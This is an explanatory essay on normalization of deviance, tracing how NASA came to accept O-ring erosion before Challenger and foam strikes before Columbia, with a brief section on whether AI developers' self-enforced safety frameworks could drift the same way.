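# Normalization of deviance in safety-critical organizations and AI developers

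## What normalization of deviance means

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which an organization comes to treat a departure from its own safety standard as acceptable, partly because nothing terrible has happened yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. One of the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, had failed. NASA had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals, and had kept flying. Even competent people who follow procedure can lead an organization to exceed a limit it set for itself.

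The "deviance" at NASA was primarily in the hardware, which came back from flight with damage nobody had predicted, rather than in people breaking rules, as the word suggests. Vaughan (1997), writing for wildland firefighters in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, used "normalized" narrowly to mean that engineers and managers, in official decisions, considered information they had first read as a signal of potential danger and reinterpreted it as acceptable. They followed the rules as they did so, which she called "conformity". Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, use the term more loosely for a practice that violates safety norms but comes to seem normal because no disaster follows. The difference matters to anyone reading an organization's records, because in Vaughan's sense an organization can exceed its limits even when every required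 signature is on file.

### The cycle of acceptance

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) worked through NASA's documents in order and found a five-step sequence that repeated launch after launch. First, a signal of potential danger appears, such as unexpected damage to a used booster. Someone with authority then officially records the danger. Engineers review the evidence to work out what caused the damage and how much more the part could withstand. Managers and engineers then officially declare the risk acceptable. Finally, the shuttle flies again, and if it returns safely, they continue to treat the risk as acceptable.

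No step in this sequence was careless. An experimental vehicle was bound to produce surprises, and in 1981, before the first shuttle flight, NASA wrote a procedure for deciding which remaining risks it could accept in flight. It also issued waivers, which were formal permissions to proceed without meeting a stated requirement. Vaughan found that a NASA waiver was a signed document showing that an extra review had taken place, although the presidential commission that investigated the accident had taken "waive" to mean "ignore".

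Deviance becomes normal when people judge each new deviation against the last one they accepted instead of the original standard. Vaughan regarded the first acceptance as the critical one. Engineers had expected no damage to the seals, found some, and judged it tolerable. That judgement gave them a numerical standard, and once a flight had succeeded under it, the standard became the precedent for the next decision. In a hypothetical case, the original limit on some kind of wear is 10 units, and reviewers will tolerate a reading 1 unit above whatever they last accepted. They accept 11 because it is close to 10, then 12 because it is close to 11. After eight rounds they are at 18, which all of them would have rejected on the first day, though no step was larger than the first. If they had kept comparing readings with the original limit, they would have seen that the eighth request exceeded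 it by 80 percent.

Engineers also learn in roughly this way. A team that finds a part is tougher than its designers thought has good reason to revise the limit, so an observer cannot tell from the five steps alone whether an organization is normalizing deviance or learning.

NASA came to accept damaged seals largely because flights with them had returned safely. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette: the agency kept flying with damaged seals because it had got away with it the time before. Vaughan rejects the comparison because the engineers relied on analysis as well as luck. They believed, for example, that a second ring would hold if the first failed. She is probably right about what they believed, but Feynman has the stronger argument about how little past success proved. The shuttle had completed 24 flights without a loss before the Challenger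 accident, but a vehicle that fails on average once in 25 flights still has about a 38 percent chance of doing that.

The warnings were also easy to discount. Some were what Vaughan calls mixed signals, in which a flight with damage was followed by a repair and then several flights without damage. Others were weak, because the damage followed unusual circumstances that nobody expected to recur. Once damage appeared on every flight, it became routine, and engineers took its regularity as a sign that they understood the joint.

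### The amoral calculator

A simpler explanation is the "amoral calculator" view, that managers know they are endangering people, weigh the danger against the schedule, and go ahead because they put the schedule first. The commission's 1986 report suggested this by describing deadline pressure, broken rules and suppressed objections, and Vaughan believed it at first. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the report seemed to show "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind."

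To test the idea that NASA managers had knowingly broken safety rules, Vaughan checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's own procedures. The managers had followed the rules in each case. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that conduct outsiders see as deviant can become normal and acceptable to insiders. Her other findings did not fit that idea of knowing rule-breaking either. The contractor's engineers who argued against the Challenger launch had themselves written the earlier risk assessments and recommended flying. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference on the eve of the launch, but the commission that investigated the accident called only the seven who had opposed launching as witnesses.

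The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Replacing the managers makes sense if they were gambling with other people's lives, but if the fault lies in how the organization reviews risk, their successors will come to the same conclusions. NASA did transfer the responsible managers or see them into early retirement, and in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to another problem that it had accepted flight after flight. In *System Effects*, Vaughan traces both losses to the same organizational causes. *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's official report, uses "normalization of deviance" in a heading. This corroborates her account less than it appears to, because she had joined the board's staff and written a chapter of the report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited* (2006).

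Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who had fought hardest against the launch, identified a weakness in Vaughan's account. When she sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, he complained, "You make us sound like puppets." Vaughan herself describes managers intimidating the engineers with angry challenges the night before the launch. She also describes engineers who had deep concerns by 1985 but kept making formal assessments in favour of launching. Those engineers did not quite share a sincere belief that all was well. Her evidence is stronger against the view that managers steadily overruled engineers in the years before the accident, since both groups took part in the reviews and agreed.

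### Pressure, secrecy and the burden of proof

To explain why nobody broke this cycle of growing acceptance, Vaughan looked at the organization around the engineers, starting with its funding. Production pressure is the influence of schedule, cost or competition on decisions about safety. NASA faced this pressure because it had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress a kind of space bus that would largely pay for itself, so further funding came to depend on keeping to the timetable.

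The pressure seldom came as an order to cut corners. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more of his day on parachutes than on the seals. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive equipment, whereas seal damage "didn't have serious economic consequences." Vaughan notes that NASA did halt flights for problems that plainly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct. But it never devoted the time and money to thoroughly analyze the ambiguous problems, which the shuttle seemed to withstand.

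Vaughan also describes structural secrecy, her term for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight, without anyone hiding it. NASA examined each launch in a four-tier Flight Readiness Review. At the lowest tier, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, according to Vaughan, the same material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Everyone at the agency knew that the seals suffered damage, but the contradictory data and the doubt were lost on the way up. The safety staff could not supply what was missing. Vaughan writes that NASA's internal safety organization depended on the agency for its budget and could not run its own tests, and that the outside panel inspected only occasionally. The panel heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious.

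The last of these conditions is the burden of proof. At NASA it shifted to those who objected to flying, though one would expect those who want to proceed with something dangerous to have to show that it is safe. The chief engineer of the booster project told Vaughan that nobody had pushed for a redesign because one had to show "a technical issue that is unsafe to fly."

No one needed to announce this reversal. NASA's engineering culture demanded quantitative data for every recommendation, whether for or against launching. Data about an unprecedented situation are scarce, and when neither side could prove its case, NASA followed the default, which by the mid-1980s was to fly. Vaughan concludes, with the benefit of hindsight, that NASA was right to require numbers for a decision to launch, but that engineers' worries and hunches should have been enough to stop one. Barkett and colleagues link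 the reversal to production pressure, because an organization in a hurry wants its safety reviews to slow it down less and so demands more and more evidence from whoever argues for caution.

### Related theories of drift

Vaughan built on the work of the British sociologist Barry Turner. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner compared many kinds of disaster and found that each had an incubation period of years, in which warning signs piled up while people ignored or misread them. Vaughan then showed how this misreading happens from one meeting to the next inside a single organization.

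In the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's account, unsafe practices can become normal without any meeting approving them. His paper *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) describes everyday work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, exhaustion, and loss of safe control. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and workers try to avoid exhaustion by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both push work toward the boundary of safe control, and people may not know where it lies until they cross it.

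Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines a 1994 accident in which American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Snook calls the underlying process practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work and comes to no harm while it works alone. The danger arises when units depend on one another and each assumes the others are following the written rules. At NASA, officials changed the standard itself through a series of signed decisions. In Snook's case, practice changed while the written rules stayed the same, so reading the rules would not have revealed the drift.

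Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) emphasizes scarcity and competition, under which each small adaptation makes the next easier to justify. Dekker also warns investigators that the parts of a complex system may all be working as intended, and that a search for a broken one will miss how they interact.

These theories share a weakness because they come largely from studying disasters. Public inquiries seldom examine organizations that drifted without harm, or that noticed the drift and corrected it. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of thirty-three studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, but they grant that their own three case histories, including Challenger, cannot show how often drift ends in failure.

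### Why the question arises for AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models have also set limits for themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework, a policy on which model abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection, such as the ability to give someone with little training real help in making a biological weapon. A safeguard requirement is the protection required at that threshold, such as security against theft of the model or monitoring for dangerous requests. In the simplest case, the company tests a new model and holds it back if it reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. But the company that wants to release the model also sets the threshold, runs the tests and, as Barkett and colleagues stress,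 enforces the result on itself. It can also revise the policy, and each revision may look like a small change from the previous version. Barkett and colleagues argue that the conditions for the kind of drift seen at NASA are already present in AI development, though they concede that the revisions so far are also consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions.

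## Challenger: O-ring damage accepted flight by flight

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel cylinders packed with solid fuel, and hot gas could escape wherever two cylinders met. In the joints made by the contractor, Morton Thiokol, the rim of one cylinder slid into a U-shaped channel on the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint one behind the other, with putty between them and the burning fuel. At ignition the gas would push on the putty, the putty would compress the air behind it, and the air would force the first, or primary, ring into the narrow gap between the metal surfaces. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring would seal the gap in the same way, and the whole sequence had to happen within a fraction of a second.

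Thiokol had based the joint on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built, and added a second O-ring for extra safety. In the Titan, the insulation of neighbouring segments fitted tightly together and kept most of the hot gas away from the ring, whereas Thiokol's rings had only putty in front of them. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn rubber off them. The design therefore allowed for no erosion, and this is the baseline for judging the damage NASA later accepted.

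### A backup that might not work

In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its engineers expected the pressure to tighten the joint, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inch, an effect they called joint rotation. Thiokol reported the result to the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, but did not consider it serious and planned no further tests of it.

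Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought the problem was very serious. He wrote that October that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable" and recommended changing the joint. He also drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed in January 1978 and January 1979. In the second, he warned that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal altogether. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

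NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R" in 1980. The 1 meant that the joint's failure could destroy the shuttle, and the R meant that the joint had a redundant part, the secondary ring. But in the same entry, NASA acknowledged that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure.

An O-ring first eroded in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. Hot gas ate 0.053 inch (1.3 millimetres) into a primary ring in a field joint, one of the joints that crews assembled at the launch site. No field joint on a recovered booster ever showed deeper erosion of a primary ring. Marshall did not report the damage to the top-level review for the next flight or enter it in its problem-tracking system.

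Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray was right about the secondary ring, and that December they removed the R from the rating. The new rating conflicted with the shuttle's requirement that such a system be able to survive a failure and still end the mission safely. NASA headquarters waived the requirement on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two officials told the Rogers Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Michael Weeks, who had signed it, denied this and recalled that people in the program considered the boosters one of their least worrisome components.

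NASA had formally recorded that the secondary ring might fail, but Glynn Lunney, then the shuttle program's manager, approved the waiver on the assumption that the ring would work except in the worst combination of part dimensions. Others at Marshall and Thiokol assumed the same, and some of their documents still listed the joint as 1R long after the change.

### A safety margin made out of damage

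The shuttle that flew on 3 February 1984 came back with erosion in two joints, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers had calculated that a jet of gas through a hole in the putty could remove at most 0.090 inch from a primary ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch cut away had still held at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the pressure in the motor. Based on these figures, Marshall recorded that erosion was not a constraint on future launches, and headquarters approved the next flight while accepting that more erosion might occur.

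The margin between the two figures was 0.005 inch, or between five and six percent. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half, because rings had sealed in tests with 0.125 inch missing and the worst erosion seen in a field joint was 0.053 inch. He used the worst damage so far, while the flight reviews had used the worst damage predicted, and neither comparison used the original limit of zero damage.

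Richard Feynman attacked this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report. He explained that a safety factor is spare strength to cover loads and flaws the designer has not foreseen. If an engineer designs a bridge to carry a certain load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. It has failed to do what its designer intended, even though it is still standing. Erosion was likewise "a clue that something was wrong", and engineers could not tell from its depth on earlier flights how deep it would go on the next.

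He also examined the mathematical model behind the erosion estimates. Its developers calculated how much heat the gas jet would deliver, then assumed that the loss of rubber rose with that heat to the power of 0.58, a number they got by fitting data on a similar material. The data points ranged from half to twice the fitted values. Twice the predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inch would be 0.180 inch, deeper than the cut in any ring that had sealed in the tests.

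The leak test caused some of the O-ring damage. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks, and the air could blow holes in the putty, through which jets of hot gas later reached the primary ring. When NASA doubled the test pressure in the nozzle joint, where the exhaust nozzle meets the booster, from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 percent. At 200 pounds it reached 88 percent. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell both told the Rogers Commission that they had known about this effect. They had a good reason to raise the pressure, since at low pressure the putty could hold the air in and hide a ring that was not sealing. But they were knowingly accepting more frequent erosion in exchange for a better leak test, which made sense only if erosion was tolerable.

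Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure would mean losing about one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches. The official responsible for range safety had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might bring this below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA replied that it relied on engineering judgement instead of such statistics for crewed flight, but this did not explain why its engineers judged the risk a thousand times greater than its managers did. The managers' figure also had little calculation behind it, since IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes the shuttle's system-level safety assessments as entirely qualitative.

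Feynman found that NASA had also loosened its rules for turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. At first it certified an engine for only half the time that two sample engines had each run without failure. It later allowed blades to run for 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found a crack after that much running. Eventually some argued that a cracked blade counted as a failure only if it broke right through.

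### Two warnings in 1985

On 24 January 1985 NASA launched a shuttle after a spell of exceptional cold, with the O-rings at about 53°F (12°C). Gas blew past the primary rings in a field joint on each booster, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's seal specialist, found the grease between the rings burnt black. He considered this leak worse than earlier erosion, because a ring erodes much faster while gas is flowing around it than after it has sealed.

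Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made the leak more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way. Thiokol concluded that this was "not desirable" but "acceptable." The briefing at Marshall was 18 pages long. The Rogers Commission found that by the top-level review in February, it had become a single page that did not mention temperature.

Cold matters because an O-ring has to spring back quickly to follow the metal as the joint opens, and cold rubber is stiff. That spring, Thiokol measured this on a test bench by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving them apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, far longer than a booster takes to reach full pressure. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

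The next warning came when Thiokol's engineers took apart a booster from the flight of 29 April 1985. They found that a primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch to erosion, almost twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inch. The secondary ring was also eroded but had held. Mulloy explained that the maximum applied only to rings that sealed, and that a leak check at 100 pounds had failed to detect that this ring was not sealing. The remedy was to check at 200 pounds. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, objected that if the analysis had been wrong about the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint was suspect too. Mulloy replied that the field joints already got the 200-pound check.

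In July 1985 Marshall placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under Marshall's 1980 definition, a constraint stood until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy waived it for each of the next six flights. He told the Rogers Commission that a constraint required him to present the latest damage at the flight review and show that it was within past experience. Interpreted that way, the constraint could hardly stop a launch, because each flight that came back with damage expanded the past experience he would use to judge the next one.

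The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint, for which Marshall had recorded no constraint. Mulloy's superiors in the shuttle program did not know the constraint existed. In December Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problems in the tracking system, even though its engineers were still looking for a fix. When the commission's chairman asked Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." An entry of 23 January 1986 marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry a clerical error, but because of it the constraint did not come up in the review for Challenger.

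By then, both Thiokol and NASA were treating the seals as a problem. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his vice president that if a failure like April's happened in a field joint, it could kill a crew. In August Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every known case of erosion. They urged faster work on a solution but advised that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. Thiokol drew up 43 possible designs for a better field joint, but in October Boisjoly's colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report on the seal team's slow progress with the word "HELP!" Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. He told the Rogers Commission that he had said so, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." The commission concluded that the August briefing alone contained enough information to require a correction before the next flight.

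### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Ebeling heard that the temperature at Cape Canaveral might fall to 18°F overnight. He called the seal engineers together, and by evening Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the managers at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida were on a conference call. Thiokol's engineers faxed their charts, and Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, presented their recommendation that NASA not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F.

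The engineers who wanted to stop the launch had taken their minimum temperature from the January 1985 flight, which survived despite the worst leak of hot gas yet seen in a field joint. That made the limit awkward to defend. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that he had inspected both and the cold flight had been much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not, and that he had been trying since October to get more data on how cold rubber behaves.

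Mulloy argued that Thiokol's data did not change the accepted case for flying. He objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. He also said that with a 53-degree limit, NASA might not be able to launch until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

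Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for delay, Boisjoly with photographs of the blackened grease and Thompson with a sketch of the joint. Both stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without asking the engineers for a vote. According to the Rogers Commission, their case for launching was that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. Their final argument thus included both a safety margin based on earlier damage and a backup that NASA had officially stopped relying on in 1982.

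Lund told the commission that he had realized only days afterwards how far the roles had switched. Thiokol was used to proving to Marshall that its motors were ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could. At Kennedy, Thiokol's Allan McDonald kept objecting during the break and after the call. He could see why NASA disputed the 53-degree limit, but he believed the motor was qualified only down to 40°F and could not see how anyone could accept a launch below that. Mulloy replied that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which stayed much warmer than the rings.

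At five the next morning, Mulloy told Marshall's director that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. The officials with authority over the launch did not hear about the dispute. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F (12°C) limit. The joint was at about 31°F (−1°C) when Challenger lifted off.

### The flights missing from the chart

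When the managers looked for a link between temperature and damage that night, they compared only the flights with damaged field joints. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage, which showed that warm joints usually held. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the risk in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). Using data from the 23 earlier launches whose boosters NASA had recovered, they fitted a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of O-ring damage changed with temperature. They found strong evidence that cold increased the damage. They also estimated that a field joint had at least a 13 percent chance of failing catastrophically at 31°F, and that waiting for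 a 60°F day would have reduced the chance to about 2 percent.

The 13 percent figure is less reliable, because it extends the trend 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record. Higher leak-check pressure, rather than cold, could also explain the damage. Junker (1998) points out in a teaching note on the data that the pressure rose over the same years, and that all four cold flights came after the increase. But the pattern holds among the fifteen flights whose field joints had the 200-pound check. All four cold flights had damage in those joints, compared with two of the eleven warmer ones. These numbers are small, but Boisjoly could have offered them when the managers asked him for data.

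### Rules or power

The Rogers Commission faulted Marshall's managers for trying to settle serious problems internally, and thought the launch would probably not have gone ahead if the officials above them had known the facts. It also concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position against its own engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer."

Vaughan saw the same night as another instance of her cycle of acceptance, in which Thiokol's engineers presented an argument with less quantitative support than Marshall usually required. Some testimony supports her. Boisjoly told the commission that the bench tests had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. Hardy had also promised not to overrule the contractor, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation.

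Her critics reply that this account leaves out who had the power to say no. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, his standard work on accidents in complex systems, that Vaughan had replaced power with culture in her explanation. Participants also disagreed about how free Thiokol had been to decide. McDonald testified that NASA had "directed" the company to reassess its data, which Mulloy denied. Boisjoly felt that his managers were under heavy pressure, and in July 1985 he had warned them that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if they did not solve the seal problem. Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him.

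Vaughan's claim that the managers followed the rules is also open to challenge. The Rogers Commission read NASA's procedures as requiring Marshall to report launch constraints to the program office above it, and Marshall had not reported the O-ring constraint.

The critics have the better case about the night itself. The engineers' managers took over the decision during those thirty minutes, after an important customer had objected, even though the engineers' evidence had not become weaker. But power explains much less about the years before. If Thiokol had held firm, NASA would have waited for a warmer day and then flown the same joint, and most of the engineers who had opposed the launch would have agreed. The statisticians estimated that the chance of catastrophe at 60°F was still about 1 in 50.

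## Columbia: foam strikes after the reforms

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint and flew 87 successful shuttle missions. On 1 February 2003, it lost Columbia and another crew of seven. During launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole as Columbia came back into the atmosphere. Foam had been falling off the tank since the early flights.

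The Rogers Commission had asked for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA created an office in July 1986 but gave its head no such authority. Safety staff at the field centres still got most of their funding from the programs they oversaw. Congress's audit agency criticized this arrangement in 1990, but NASA left it in place. In 1999 a review team warned that the shuttle program was using past success to justify taking more risk.

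### From violation to maintenance

The shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and a layer of foam kept ice from forming on it. The original specification prohibited the critical zone of the tank from shedding debris during launch, apart from insulation normally worn away by heat. NASA's designers relied on this, so they required the heat shield of the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew, to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a penny dropped from one foot.

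Debris hit the orbiter on every flight. The largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-shaped wedge on the tank near the struts that held the orbiter's nose. When foam came off, NASA normally recorded an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant that someone had to solve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how the agency's treatment of foam and other debris changed:

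| Date | What happened | How NASA treated it |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Debris damage on the first flight; over 300 tiles replaced | Engineers said they would have struggled to clear the flight had they known |
| 1983 | First known foam loss from the left bipod ramp | Anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| 1990 | Second known loss from the ramp | Anomaly, closed after a partial fix; foam described that year as a "turnaround" (maintenance) issue |
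| 1992 | Third known loss; largest area of tile damage so far | "Accepted flight risk" in one office, no safety issue in another |
| 1993 | Foam loss on two flights | "In-family", meaning within past experience |
| 1997 | 308 hits on one orbiter | Anomaly, closed after nine trial flights at an "acceptable level" |
| October 2002 | Foam from the ramp hits a booster | No anomaly recorded |

The two labels from 1992 contradict each other. NASA defined an "accepted risk" as a real threat the agency had decided to tolerate, while a problem that was not a "safety-of-flight issue" posed no threat. Managers came to use the two labels almost interchangeably. Foam loss did not fit the definition of an accepted risk either, because that covered only circumstances unlikely to recur. The "in-family" label had the same flaw as the launch constraint on the O-rings, since NASA applied it by comparing new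 damage with old damage. NASA at first classed the 1997 damage as outside past experience and investigated it, but ten missions later it considered the problem solved because foam loss had returned to its usual level.

NASA kept working on the foam. Engineers drilled holes to release trapped gas, made some sections thinner and changed how technicians applied it. The agency also had a 1990 study in which Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight and attributed about 40 percent of that risk to debris. But their estimate covered only the tiles, and the foam that destroyed Columbia hit a different material.

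Atlantis also had a very close call in December 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap struck it. On the second day of the flight, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. The orbiter landed with 707 dents and one tile missing. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the commander later told the Board that hot gas might have burned through without the plate.

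### The decision of October 2002

On 7 October 2002, a 12-inch piece of the left ramp came off during the launch of Atlantis and tore a three-inch-deep gouge in the insulation on a booster. The analysts who reviewed launch film recommended recording an anomaly. At a meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, the head of the shuttle program, managers instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy. They set the due date for 5 December, although the next shuttle was to launch on 10 November, and later let it slip until after Columbia's flight.

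Because the foam loss was classified only as an "action", NASA could launch without resolving it. Program rules also did not require anyone to raise it at Columbia's readiness review, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no discussion of it in the review's documents.

On 31 October, Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for the November launch. According to his slides, foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, the ramp's design had not changed, experienced people had applied the foam, and the chance of losing it was "no higher/no lower than previous flights." In fact, NASA had changed the ramp's design. An unchanged chance of foam loss was also a poor reason to fly, because the ramp had just lost foam and could lose it again.

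NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would keep its foam. Its staff had counted only the flights since the last loss they knew of, and had given the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam, the same weight as the left. The Board later counted seven losses from the left ramp in 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 percent. At that rate, there was a 19 percent chance of at least one loss in the next two flights. In October, NASA knew of only four of the seven losses, because two had gone unnoticed and the one on Columbia's last flight had not yet happened. But even four losses came to nearly 6 percent of those flights.

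Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned the argument, and the meeting's participants agreed to call foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue." They approved the launch without changing the tank. Linda Ham, a senior shuttle manager who attended, wrote to Dittemore in January that the "rationale was lousy then and still is."

Schedule pressure may help explain why she and the others did not say so in October. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The date came from a 2001 plan to restore the confidence of Congress and the White House in a late and over-budget project, and managers at first thought it realistic. But by late summer 2002, delays had left them with ten flights to launch in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. In December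 the program managers expected to be one or two months late, even with holiday work and a third shift, but they kept the target. The November flight also had to bring home a station crew before the crew exceeded a 180-day limit in orbit.

Senior managers told the Board there was no undue pressure, but the workforce described a great deal of it. The Board believed the workforce, but concluded only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions about foam. It had no evidence that anyone had knowingly put the date ahead of the crew's safety, and NASA had gradually begun to accept foam strikes long before the date was set.

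### Pictures that nobody could justify

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. According to a case study by NASA (2013), a piece of foam about two feet long came off the left ramp 81.7 seconds into the flight. It hit the underside of the left wing at over 400 miles per hour, near the reinforced carbon panels that protected its front edge. Film analysts found the strike the next day, but none of their cameras showed what it had done to the wing.

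Engineers from Boeing, a shuttle contractor, worked through a holiday weekend and estimated the foam's size and speed very accurately. By their figures, it carried well over 10,000 foot-pounds of energy, more than a million times the design limit, though it struck at a shallow angle.

Engineers predicted the damage with Crater, an equation for how deeply a projectile would penetrate a tile. For pieces of the same shape, the predicted depth rises in proportion to diameter, and it increases with density and speed. Engineers had checked the equation against tests with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam that hit Columbia measured about 1,200 cubic inches. The analyst who ran the numbers had used Crater only twice before and did not consult the more experienced team in California that had done this work.

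Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this because the equation had overestimated damage in the small-scale tests and didn't account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. For the carbon panels, they used a similar formula based on tests with ice, which showed penetration at angles above 15 degrees. One of their scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees, but they judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. After the accident, investigators fired a similar block of foam at a panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

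The engineers knew how uncertain their analysis was and wanted pictures of the wing. The film analysts, a contractor's manager and the team assessing the damage each asked for them separately. On 22 January the Defense Department began preparing to photograph Columbia in orbit. Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures, but she did not ask the engineers assessing the damage. None of the managers said yes, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

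Those engineers learned that they had to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures. They could not, because they needed the pictures to find out how serious the damage was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had required them to prove the situation unsafe, when NASA would normally require proof that it was safe. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the team, drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", then decided not to send it over his superiors' heads.

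On 24 January the team reported that its analysis had uncertainties but did not show a danger to the flight. Ham's group heard a short oral summary without the charts. She asked whether the damage would only require replacing tiles after landing, and the manager giving the summary agreed. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

Rocha and several colleagues agreed on 27 January that there was no safety-of-flight issue, though most of the engineers still wanted pictures. As with Challenger, it is therefore too simple to say that managers ignored engineers who knew the danger. There was also some basis for believing that foam could not break the carbon panels, which were much tougher than their specification required, according to Board findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now. But nobody had tested a panel against a piece of foam this large, and managers turned down the request for pictures,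 which were the easiest way to check for damage.

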